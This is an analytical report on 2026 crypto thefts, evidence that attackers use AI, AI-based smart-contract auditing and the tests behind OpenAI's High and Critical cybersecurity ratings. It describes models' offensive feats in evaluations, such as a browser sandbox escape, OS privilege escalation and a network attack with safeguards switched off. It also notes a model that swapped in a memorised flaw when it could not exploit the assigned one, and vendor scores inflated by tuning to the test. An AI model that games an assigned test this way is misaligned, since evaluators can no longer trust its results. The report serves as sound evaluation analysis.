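Most attacks exploited flaws in contracts, but most of the money went in other ways. These figures for the same six months come from CertiK's *Hack3D* (2026), which uses a broader definition of an incident:

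| Type of attack | Incidents | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in code | 204 | $151.6 million | $0.7 million |
| Phishing | 63 | $366.3 million | $5.8 million |
| Wallet compromise (stolen control of the keys that authorise transfers) | 33 | $444.5 million | $13.5 million |
| All incidents, including other types | 344 | $1,315.7 million | $3.8 million |

Flaws in code accounted for 59% of the incidents and 11.5% of the losses. TRM Labs found a similar split. Contract exploits made up 125 of its 207 incidents, but about 76% of the money was lost to attacks on keys, credentials and the systems that sign transfers. Blockaid, a third security firm, puts that share at 74%, according to Unchained's *Crypto Lost $1.1 Billion Across 212 Exploits in H1 2026* (2026). The three firms counted many of the same thefts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements.

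Two thefts in April, from the applications Drift Protocol and KelpDAO, account for about $577 million of TRM Labs' $972 million total. CertiK names both as the main wallet compromises, but their combined losses exceed its total for that category, so it must have counted at least one elsewhere. It can't have counted either in the code category, because each was larger than all the code losses combined.

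Beyer's figures suggest that a test of skill with contract code was relevant to about half of the money stolen from 2022 to early 2026. CertiK's figures suggest that the share was much smaller in the first half of 2026.

The trackers disagree about whether attacks became more common. TRM Labs' count more than doubled from 83 incidents in the first half of 2025, while CertiK's barely moved, from 345 to 344. A drop in phishing incidents in CertiK's data, from 132 to 63, explains part of the difference. Without phishing, CertiK's count rose 32%, from 213 to 281. Both datasets therefore show an increase in attacks other than phishing, but its size depends heavily on what each firm counts.

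Losses were higher in the autumn. The security firm PeckShield counted $6.48 billion in October and $268.8 million in November, according to CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026). CertiK's November total was similar, at $268.2 million. Eleven wallet breaches accounted for $207.6 million of it, according to Rivas (2026), in *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*.

### The Binance theft

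Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, accounted for nearly all of October's losses. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) reports that about $6.4 billion left the exchange's wallets on 29 October, while Binance puts the loss at about $6.3 billion. Either figure is more than 40 times the total CertiK recorded for thefts through flawed code in the first half of the year.

The money was in hot wallets, which an exchange keeps connected to its systems so that it can pay withdrawals. The transfers had valid signatures, so the blockchains executed them. According to *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026), investigators believe the thieves reached the withdrawal systems through a software engineer's laptop. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group.

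Despite its headline, Constantin's article says that nobody had confirmed that the thieves used AI. Security experts suspected it because the attack was complex and precise. They think AI models may be helping the group study possible victims, find weak points and trick staff into giving access. Federico Charosky of the security firm Quorum Cyber said attackers commonly approach exchange engineers with fake job interviews and persuade them to install malicious code. This tactic is consistent with the use of AI but does not require it.

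A contract audit would not have prevented this theft, and an agent's exploit score on EVMbench is weak evidence of whether it could carry out a similar one. If the investigators are right, the thieves had to get into an employee's laptop and then reach the withdrawal systems, and EVMbench does not test either skill.

### Evidence that attackers use AI

A blockchain records what a thief's transactions did but not how the thief devised them, so an attack designed by an agent can look exactly like one designed by a person. Direct evidence of an agent's role therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as a captured computer, an AI company's records or the victim's own systems.

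In one well-documented case, Chainalysis, which helps the police trace stolen crypto, confirmed in October 2026 that attackers had used agentic AI techniques against it. Maldonado (2026) reports in *Chainalysis hackeada por un conjunto de agentes de IA* that the attackers exposed customer data but did not reach the company's investigations or credentials. They breached the company's systems rather than stealing from a smart contract.

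The public evidence of AI use in thefts from contracts is mostly indirect. DL News acknowledges that researchers struggle to identify specific cases, but several security experts told it that AI-assisted attacks were happening at scale. Stephen Ajayi of the security firm Hacken pointed to identical exploit attempts on many contracts at once, which Ajayi called consistent with "scripted or agent-driven reconnaissance". But thieves were automating attacks with ordinary programs long before language models, and such a program is at least as likely as an agent to repeat the same attempt without adapting it.

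Chainalysis has also identified thefts from five applications whose vulnerable contracts had no published source code, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors*. Keeping the source private offers limited protection because the compiled code, which the EVM runs, is still public. A thief can decompile it into something closer to readable source, and language models can then search the result for errors much faster than a person could.

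EVMbench gives agents readable source code, but these thefts show that keeping source code unpublished does not reliably stop attackers on live blockchains. They don't show that the attackers used AI, since skilled people could read decompiled contracts before language models existed.

TRM Labs said that the attackers behind the two April thefts appeared to have used AI to choose targets and design exploits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026). Much of the argument rests on how sophisticated the thefts were, which is weak evidence on its own because well-funded state hackers can improve without AI. In its half-year report, TRM Labs attributes both thefts to North Korea and describes them as sophisticated compromises of infrastructure, but does not mention AI.

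The chief executive of Immunefi, which runs bug bounties for crypto projects, has claimed that AI caused a surge in attacks. Immunefi's own report seems at first to conflict with that claim. According to The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026), the report found that annual losses from DeFi exploits had fallen 74% from their 2022 peak, to $680.3 million, and that the median loss had fallen 75%. The report credits bug bounties, audit competitions and continuous security work for the decline.

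Both statements can be true, because attacks can become more common while the typical theft gets smaller. The $680.3 million total is for 2025, so it is not evidence for or against a surge in 2026, and it is higher than the $534 million lost in 2024. Immunefi has a commercial reason to make both points, since a surge in attacks gives projects a reason to buy protection and falling losses suggest that the protection works.

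The claim of a surge depends largely on timing. Agents' exploit scores rose quickly between August 2025 and February 2026, and TRM Labs then recorded its two busiest quarters. Some details also fit an AI explanation. Most of the additional thefts were small contract exploits, as Yukseloglu predicted, and CertiK reports that a growing share of attacks on flawed code hit contracts more than a year old. Cheaper searches for flaws would make old contracts with small balances worth attacking.

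But other explanations fit too. TRM Labs attributes the rise to the growing number of applications and tokens that thieves can attack. It also says attacks increasingly combine several manipulations instead of relying on a single coding flaw. In Peng and colleagues' tests of early 2026, agents struggled most with attacks that involved several interacting contracts. Either newer models had overcome this weakness by the summer, or skilled people were behind many of the thefts. AI probably contributed to the increase, but the public figures don't show how much.

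AI can also contribute to a theft by writing the vulnerable code. In February 2026 the auditor known as Pashov traced a loss of $1.78 million to a contract that valued one token at about $1 instead of about $2,200. The project's records listed Claude as a co-author of the changes, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Claude Generated Code Linked to $1.78M DeFi Hack* (2026). The records don't show who wrote the faulty line, and people at the project still chose to deploy it. Pashov named the model as Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best detect score when EVMbench came out the next day.

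### An AI audit from scan to repair

The most detailed account from defenders is *The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026), which describes how the Ethereum Foundation's security team ran groups of AI agents on the code that Ethereum depends on. The targets included contracts, cryptographic code and the software that nodes run. The agents found real bugs, including one that would have let an attacker remotely crash part of the nodes' communication software. The team was more surprised by how little of the work went into finding bugs and how much went into sorting the real ones from the rest.

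During the scan, some agents turn a broad question into precise hypotheses. Each hypothesis includes a rule that must always hold, a way it might fail, and the evidence that would show whether it does. Other agents each take one hypothesis, trace the relevant code and try to make the failure happen. A third group reviews what the others have covered and writes hypotheses for the gaps. The agents coordinate by recording their claims in a shared code repository.

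The team then triages the resulting candidates, most of which are wrong, duplicates or outside the audit's scope. For each one that remains, the team checks whether a real attacker could reach the flaw in a normal setup and compares the cost of the attack with the damage. A list of known and rejected issues keeps agents from reporting them again.

The team accepts a finding only if it comes with a self-contained program that reproduces the failure in the real code and that someone other than its author can run. Even a working demonstration can be misleading, because an agent may trigger a crash that occurs only in the developers' test version or start from a value that no outsider could supply. A person makes the final decision on every finding.

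Developers repair the flaw and test the fix. EVMbench's hint experiments suggest that agents can do much of this work once someone has confirmed the flaw.

An agent can attempt a theft from a smart contract in a sandbox, so confirming a suspected flaw is easy to automate. But rejecting every unconfirmed finding would also discard real flaws that the agent can't demonstrate. In Peng and colleagues' tests on recent incidents, requiring a profitable theft as proof would have excluded every correct finding. It is safer to require only a demonstration that the contract breaks one of its own rules, and to have a person examine serious suspected flaws that the agent can't demonstrate.

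Baxevanis does not publish the share of candidates that proved real, arguing that it would say more about the code than about the method. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose that an agent checks 1,000 places in a program, reports 90% of the real flaws and wrongly reports 5% of the harmless places:

- If 50 of the places contain flaws, it reports 45 real flaws and about 48 false ones, so its precision is about 49%.
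- If only two contain flaws, it reports about two real flaws and 50 false ones, so its precision is between 3% and 4%.

The agent is equally skilled in both cases, but almost every alarm on the second program is false because that program has fewer flaws. This matches the team's experience that hardly any suspected flaws are confirmed in mature, heavily audited code. EVMbench's codebases all contained at least one serious flaw, so agents would probably have lower precision on code that auditors have already cleaned up.

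Baxevanis says that the bottleneck has moved "from finding bugs to trusting the results". Other companies have had similar experiences. Baxevanis cites an Anthropic agent that produced about 1,000 candidate reports on Python software. Ranking and expert review narrowed these to a top group, about 86% of which proved valid. The software company Elastic reports in *Agents vs. agents* (2026) that it received more than 1,390 bug reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined.

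Elastic blames language models for the flood of reports and now also uses AI to sort them. Its triage agent costs about $2 per report and agrees with human decisions 85% of the time. At that rate, it would have disagreed with people on about 200 of the 1,390 reports. The more serious error would be dismissing a real flaw in a contract, because depositors could lose everything they deposited. A false report that gets through wastes an hour or two of someone's time.

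### The tools from OpenAI and Paradigm

OpenAI's Aardvark follows much the same sequence. It analyzes a whole code repository to work out what the software needs to protect, examines new changes, tries to trigger suspected flaws in a sandbox, and proposes repairs for a person to review. It works on software in general, not only smart contracts. OpenAI introduced it in October 2025, released it more widely alongside EVMbench, and relaunched it as Codex Security in March 2026.

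Paradigm built its auditing agent from EVMbench's software. In detect mode, that software has an agent report flaws but doesn't confirm that they are real. If the product works the same way, its users have to check the flaws themselves. In Gao and colleagues' results, GPT-5.5 reported about seven flaws per codebase, of which about two matched the answer key. A small team could check seven flaws in a reasonable time, though it would need someone who understands contracts well enough to judge them.

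Xiao and colleagues' simulated scan of new contracts cost $1.22 per contract in model fees. At that price, OpenAI's $10 million in credits would cover about eight million contracts, while the same sum would pay for only 200 human audits at $50,000 each. The credits are for cyber defence in general, so only part of them will go to contracts, and a thorough audit would cost far more than one quick attempt. The credits also pay only for scanning, which agents have already made cheap, and not for people to check the findings. The Ethereum Foundation's team found that this checking was most of the work.

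### What the vendors' scores are worth

Companies that sell AI audits now use EVMbench in their marketing. Cecuro claims that its agent found 91.45% of the flaws, twice the best detect score at release. Cecuro almost certainly used the revised set of 117 flaws, because finding 107 of them gives 91.45%, while no whole number out of the original 120 does.

The change of version makes little difference to Cecuro's result. On the original set, its agent would have scored 89.2% if it had found none of the three removed flaws and 91.7% if it had found all three. The choice of comparison agent matters more. A general-purpose agent running GPT-5.5 with free, publicly available instructions ("skills") scored 80.8% on the original set, about 10 points below Cecuro's agent.

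Security Boulevard's *Purpose-Built AI Security Agent Detected 92% of DeFi Contracts Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Cecuro had earlier claimed a detection rate of 92%. The two figures are easy to confuse, but the earlier one comes from Cecuro's own study of contracts that thieves had exploited. According to the study, general-purpose agents without specialist guidance missed flaws because they tended to use their budget on superficial patterns. In some runs, the agent used most of it on a minor contract and never reached the vulnerable function. This explanation is plausible, and Gao and colleagues' experiment also suggests that specialist instructions can help a great deal.

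Both of Cecuro's figures may be too high, because the company tested its own product on flaws whose answers were already public. The same is true of Nethermind's EVMbench results for its AuditAgent. Scores can be inflated this way without any cheating. Developers try different instructions, keep those that raise the score, and repeat. After enough rounds, the instructions may work better on those flaws than on the next customer's code. In Park and Gleason's experiment, instructions drawn from the test cases raised GPT-5.4's success rate sevenfold, which shows how large the effect could be.

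Even if it is accurate, a recall of 91.45% doesn't measure false alarms. Cecuro's agent would get the same detect score whether it made 200 reports or 2,000 to find its 107 flaws. With 200, more than half would be correct, and the tool would be very useful. With 2,000, about 5% would be correct, and a customer would have to check an average of 50 reports for each codebase.

The answer key may also reward errors. If OpenZeppelin is right, at least two of the key's remaining entries probably describe flaws that nobody can exploit, and an excellent auditor would lose points for leaving them out. Cecuro's agent missed ten entries, so readers can't tell from its total whether it reported these flaws.

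A more convincing test would run the agent on new code before anyone has published its flaws, and report every alarm the agent raises. Vendors could do this by entering audit contests, where an independent judge rules on each submission. Zellic (2025), whose business includes Code4rena, took a less demanding approach when it introduced its AI auditor V12, presenting a sample of flaws from real thefts that V12 could detect and earlier audits had missed. These examples show that V12 can find some flaws that people overlook, but not how often, because Zellic chose them after the thefts.

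### Replacing auditors or helping them

The main arguments for replacing human auditors are cost and speed. A small team that changes its code every week cannot afford, or wait for, a human audit of every change. Zellic says such teams lack good options and presents V12 as a way to review each change. Human auditors also miss serious flaws, as the thefts from audited contracts show.

EVMbench may understate agents' ability relative to a single auditor. Its answer key contains only flaws that people found, so the human reviewers as a group score 100% by definition. An agent that finds 66% of the flaws could be better than most individual reviewers in a large contest.

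But customers hire an auditor to find all the serious flaws, and a recall that looks high for individual flaws can still leave many projects exposed. Suppose that a codebase has three serious flaws, about EVMbench's average, and that an agent has the same independent chance r of finding each one. It finds all three with probability r³:

| Recall | Chance of finding all three flaws |
|---|---|
| 65.8% (GPT-5.5) | 28% |
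| 80.8% (GPT-5.5 with skills) | 53% |
| 91.45% (Cecuro's claim) | 76% |

Some codebases are easier than others, so an agent will find every flaw in more of them than the table suggests and do worse in the rest. Still, a team that relied on the agent alone would have a substantial chance of launching with a serious flaw, even at the highest claimed score.

The flaws that agents miss may be among the most expensive. Baxevanis warns that a single agent session is bad at finding bugs that arise from a sequence of individually valid steps. The team gets better results when agents propose sequences for a separate testing program to run. Agents can also exaggerate a flaw's severity, and they write with equal confidence whether they are right or wrong. If the same model wrote the contract, its audit might repeat the mistake that caused the flaw.

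The evidence therefore favours using AI for the first pass and people for the review. Developers can scan each change as they work, fix what they can confirm, and give the auditors cleaner code. The auditors can then focus on what the application is supposed to do, how it depends on other contracts, and anything the agents missed. A short list of AI findings might make reviewers less careful with the rest of the code, so they should examine the most valuable parts before reading the agent's report.

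An AI scan is better than no check for a project that cannot afford a human audit. But the project's developers should not call the scan an audit, because depositors might then trust the contract with more money than the scan justifies.

### Who gains more from capable agents

Attackers and defenders can often use the same models, although companies reserve some of the strongest for approved users. Which side benefits more depends largely on whether the developers can still change the code.

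Before launch, developers have the advantage over thieves. They know what the contract is meant to do, can examine it before any thief sees the final version, and lose only time if they find a flaw. They also have only their own project to check, whereas a thief may have to search thousands of contracts to find one worth attacking. Developers who run the agents a thief would use should be able to fix many of the flaws those agents would find.

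After a contract launches, the advantage shifts to the thief, who needs only one flaw that the developers missed and loses little on false alarms. The thief can also wait for better tools, while the code of a contract that nobody can upgrade stays the same.

Gao and colleagues' results help show how much a thief could gain by waiting. If developers use GPT-5.5 to scan 1,000 contracts, each with one serious flaw, and it finds 65.8% of the flaws, 342 contracts still have one at launch. A thief later runs the same model with the publicly available skills, which raised its recall to 80.8%. If the agent still finds every flaw it found before, it also finds 150 of the 342 that the developers' scan missed. Fewer than 150 contracts would lose money, because the thief would not manage to exploit every flaw the agent found.

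CertiK's findings on older contracts and the ack3 study's findings on ageing audits both suggest that this delay matters. An audit from 2024 describes what reviewers could find at the time, so developers who can still change their contracts should scan them again whenever a much better model comes out.

When a contract can't be repaired quickly, its developers can still limit the damage. CryptoSlate's *Have AI agents made the entire $148 billion DeFi sector unsafe?* argues that the quickest defence is to restrict how far a single failure can spread. For example, a cap on withdrawals gives developers time to react before a thief empties the contract, if they built it in before launch.

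Recovering the money afterwards is much harder. CertiK reports that about $115 million was recovered or frozen in the first half of 2026, or 9% of the losses. Issuers can freeze only the coins they control, such as the main dollar stablecoins. After the Binance theft, the first freezes came about 54 minutes after the money began to move, and by then the thieves had exchanged $325 million of these coins for ether, which nobody can freeze.

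Old contracts that cannot be upgraded and have no limits or emergency stop are the hardest to protect. An agent can tell the developers about a flaw, but they have no way to fix it, and a public warning would also alert thieves. The safest remaining option is often for depositors to withdraw their money.

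## What the results mean for OpenAI's cybersecurity risk ratings

GPT-5.3-Codex had the best exploit score when EVMbench came out, and it was also the first model that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI based that rating on other tests and published it on 5 February 2026, thirteen days before the benchmark.

### The High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (models that speed up AI research). OpenAI reports its ratings in system cards, which describe a new model's safety tests.

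According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a model has High cybersecurity capability if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI names two ways it could do so:

- by carrying out end-to-end attacks automatically on targets that are "reasonably hardened"; or
- by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the Critical threshold, which a model can also meet in either of two ways:

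- Without human intervention, it can find and build working zero-day exploits, at every level of severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems".
- Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

A hardened target is a system whose owners have strengthened its defences. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's developers don't know about and so haven't fixed. An end-to-end operation runs from the first break-in to the attacker's goal.

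The High rating is mostly about the scale of attacks. A model would qualify if it made competent attacks easy to carry out in large numbers, even if a skilled person could have done each one. To be rated Critical, a model has to defeat strong defences with flaws or strategies that nobody has used before.

Neither definition contains a test score. OpenAI's staff run the tests, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results along with other evidence, and the company's leadership decides. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release.

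### From below High to Critical in under nine months

| Date | Model | OpenAI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High as a precaution |
| Before August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | High |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra, before release | Critical not ruled out |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra, before release | Critical |
| 5 November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical |
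| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical |

Some of these ratings are firmer than others. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex reached High, but treated it as High because it could not rule the possibility out. Astra's Critical rating also began as a precaution. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical. It added that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model came out as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

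OpenAI then regularly rated its strongest models Critical. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model built for security work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed twelve days later and found that both new models meet the Critical threshold, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

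### The tests behind the High rating

OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid discovery. It chose one test for each skill.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture the flag | Recover hidden text by solving difficult hacking puzzles | About the same | About the same |
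| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit real flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber range | Complete a multi-step attack on a simulated network | 53.3% | 80% |

OpenAI measured success differently on each of the three tests. For capture the flag, it measured whether a model solved a puzzle at least once in 12 attempts. CVE-Bench tested consistency, so OpenAI used the success rate of single attempts. The agents in that test had no source code and no description of the flaw. On the cyber range, a model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 trials.

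OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) gave GPT-5.2-Codex a range score of 72.7%, while the newer card gave it 53.3%. The model passed eight scenarios both times, but OpenAI had added four scenarios between the two cards, and GPT-5.2-Codex failed all of them, so its score fell from 8 out of 11 to 8 out of 15. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 10 of the original 11 and two of the four new ones. Comparing the 72.7% in the older card with GPT-5.3-Codex's 80% in the newer one therefore greatly understates the improvement.

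In December, OpenAI kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough, reasoning that even occasional mistakes are incompatible with large-scale attacks. The model's CVE-Bench result fell short of the bar, which lay somewhere between 87% and 90% if OpenAI used the same bar in February. OpenAI ran 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 tasks three times each, so the difference between the models is about three successes in 102 attempts. If the attempts are treated as independent, the margin of error on that difference is nearly nine percentage points, so chance could easily account for it.

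The range result is better evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was the stronger attacker. But a scenario counts as passed after one success in 16 trials, so the range score does not show consistency, which GPT-5.2-Codex had lacked.

Results from Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, were mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 86% on simulated network attacks, against 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but did slightly worse on finding and exploiting flaws, at 72% against 75%. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had also kept below High, beat both models in both categories. Irregular ran the older models in a different scaffold, so the comparison is only approximate. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed every challenge on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

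There was therefore some evidence for a High rating, but not much, and OpenAI described it with suitable caution. OpenAI calls its pass marks "canary thresholds". If a model passes all three, OpenAI can no longer be confident that it is below High, but this doesn't establish that the model is High, because doing well on the tests is "necessary but not sufficient". Capture-the-flag puzzles follow paths set by their designers, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated networks have weaker defences and less clutter than real ones.

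### The tests behind the Critical rating

By September, models did so well on CVE-Bench and OpenAI's capture-the-flag puzzles that the tests no longer distinguished between them. OpenAI retired both and assessed Astra with harder tests. The card shows many of the results as charts, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the figures. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives the same scores for Astra on ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

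| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, into working attacks | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, newer flaws | The same for 20 flaws disclosed from June to August 2026 | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Turn 869 known flaws in many kinds of software into working attacks | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find 183 flaws in two JavaScript engines | 79.1% | 85.4% |
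| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 programs function without their source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws, nearly all previously unknown, in 22 software components | 4.5% | 45.5% |

ExploitBench tests how well an agent can attack V8, a JavaScript engine, which is the part of a web browser that runs the programs in web pages. The agent receives V8's source code, a short description of a flaw and the developers' repair, and has to build an attack. It earns credit for partial progress, and the best outcome is making V8 run code of the attacker's choosing. The score combines the progress from five attempts.

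ExploitGym is stricter, giving the agent credit only if its attack takes control of the target. The agent again starts from a known flaw and an input that triggers it, and a second model checks that the attack used the intended flaw and not a shortcut. The benchmark covers 502 flaws in ordinary programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel. Bot Mutiny reports that the specialised GPT-6 Cyber later scored 48.5%. It describes ExploitGym as an OpenAI test, but OpenAI lists it among the public benchmarks it adopted.

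Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is less impressive than it looks. In one task the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different published one from memory. OpenAI acknowledges that exposure to old flaws in training may have inflated the results, and built the newer set to avoid the problem. Astra scored 39.0% on it. OpenAI appears to count only complete attacks on this set, so contamination alone doesn't explain the drop from 100%. Even so, Astra more than tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on flaws that neither model is likely to have seen, and it found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

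The most direct evidence for a Critical rating came from tests with no answer key. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and a widely used operating system, and asked it to find new flaws and break in. It could run up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas.

Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this version of the browser lacked some of the public release's defences and asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

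Astra found new flaws and built the attacks without expert guidance, which fits part of the zero-day condition well. The results support the rest less well, because two targets are not "many" and a person had to notice that the first browser attack was incomplete. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Safety overview* (2026), describes Astra slightly more loosely, as able to work on many "well-protected systems" without a person "guiding each step". The formal definition requires critical systems and no human intervention.

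Irregular's tests covered more targets. On FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved a challenge at the top level, Elite. Astra's success rate was 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for an AI model.

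Irregular's finding seems to conflict with OpenAI's successes against a hardened browser and operating system. Irregular and OpenAI may define hardening differently, or OpenAI may have given Astra more time and computing power. Either way, it is still uncertain how many strongly defended systems Astra could break into.

Evidence for the other route to Critical, new strategies from start to finish, is stronger now than when OpenAI made its decision. Astra solved nine of the ten CyScenarioBench challenges at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. Then the UK's AI Security Institute published a test of its own. In AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the target was a simulated company network with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. These are the results, including figures from Constantin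 (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models, Constantin reports. This conclusion is valuable because it comes from outside the company, but the evidence behind it has limits. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). All the runs also attacked the same network, so twelve successes out of twelve show that the model is reliable there but are weak evidence of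 how it would do on other networks.

Overall, the evidence for Astra is much stronger than the evidence for GPT-5.3-Codex was in February. The weakest part is the claim about "many" hardened systems. But a model needs to meet only one of the two conditions, and the Zero Energy results mainly concern the other condition.

### EVMbench's absence from the system cards

OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra do not mention EVMbench. In them, OpenAI explained why GPT-5.2-Codex was below High for cybersecurity risk, why GPT-5.3-Codex might have reached High, and why GPT-6 Astra was Critical.

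The first two cards came out before the benchmark, but the Astra card came out more than six months after it, when OpenAI was replacing its old tests. The company adopted four public benchmarks (ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SEC-Bench Pro and SRE-Bench) and added two internal ones. It did not choose EVMbench, even though it had helped create it, and the card gives no reason.

Anyone who cites an EVMbench score as the basis for one of these three decisions is therefore mistaken, whether or not the score would have been good evidence for it.

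### How exploit mode compares with the thresholds

EVMbench most closely matches the second way of reaching High, which is automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". Exploit mode tests discovery and exploitation together, because an agent working without hints has to find a flaw before it can use it. ExploitBench and ExploitGym don't test discovery, because they give the agent the flaw at the start.

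The difficult part is "operationally relevant", which OpenAI does not define. Its comments on CVE-Bench give an idea of what it means. The vulnerabilities in CVE-Bench are real, but OpenAI considers the test a limited measure of overall risk because it covers only web applications, whose flaws matter less to serious operations than flaws in operating systems. By that standard, smart contracts are narrower still, because a flaw in a lending market is of little use to an attacker who wants to shut down a hospital or spy on a government.

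For a thief, on the other hand, few flaws are more relevant than one that lets them take money directly. But most of EVMbench's flaws come from audit contests, so they test whether an agent can exploit that kind of code, not whether it can steal from a live contract.

The benchmark has little bearing on the other three conditions:

- **End-to-end operations (High).** An agent in EVMbench never has to enter a network, move between machines or avoid being noticed.
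- **Zero-day exploits (Critical).** Nobody tells the agent what the flaw is, but human auditors already know. They also found it within the few weeks of an audit, in code that its developers were still preparing for launch. The Critical condition requires flaws that nobody has found in systems that many people have tried to secure.
- **Novel strategies (Critical).** A working attack on EVMbench may be original, but it is usually a short series of transactions against one application. The grader doesn't require a new approach, and there are no defenders for the agent to outwit.

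The attack itself can be much easier on EVMbench than on ExploitGym. GPT-5.2 scored 23 out of 24 points on EVMbench when it received hints about the flaw and the grading. Astra, a far more capable model, scored only 42.4% on ExploitGym, even though it was also told what the flaw was. The tests differ in other ways too, but a large part of the gap must come from the targets. An attack on a contract uses the same kind of transaction that ordinary customers send, while an attack on a browser or an operating system has to get past layers of protection designed to make known flaws useless.

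A perfect score on EVMbench would not show that a model had reached High, let alone Critical. A model with a poor score could still have reached either level, because it could be bad at the programming languages used for smart contracts but excellent at breaking into networks.

### Why the scores can support a trend but not a rating

The exploit scores that OpenAI published at release move in the same direction as its ratings:

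| Model | EVMbench exploit score | OpenAI's cybersecurity rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 31.9% | Below High |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.5% | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 72.2% | Treated as High |

EVMbench provides useful support for OpenAI's February decision, which rested partly on a small change in CVE-Bench and on a simulated network that outsiders cannot easily inspect. EVMbench uses different code and a different grader, and its results also indicate that the company's models were becoming better attackers.

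These scores don't show where the High threshold lies. The largest rise, of more than 30 percentage points, was between two models that OpenAI rated below High. The rating changed to High with the next rise, of ten points, which chance could easily explain. EVMbench has too few flaws to support a pass mark as precise as the one OpenAI seems to have used for CVE-Bench.

The result also depends on who runs the test. When Peng and colleagues ran GPT-5.3-Codex on the same tasks, it scored between 41% and 50%. If OpenAI had set a pass mark of 60%, the model would have passed when OpenAI tested it but not when Peng and colleagues did.

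A simple calculation shows how much such a score should change someone's mind. Suppose an evaluator thinks a new model is equally likely to be High or just below it. Suppose also that 90% of High models would score above 70% on EVMbench, but so would 60% of the models just below High. If the new model scores above 70%, the probability that it is High becomes

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

The evaluator has learned something, but not enough to settle the rating. The numbers are invented, but the second should be fairly high, because a model can be good with smart contracts without having the other skills that High requires. The evaluator would learn even less from the score after seeing the model's results on other hacking tests, because models tend to rank similarly on different benchmarks.

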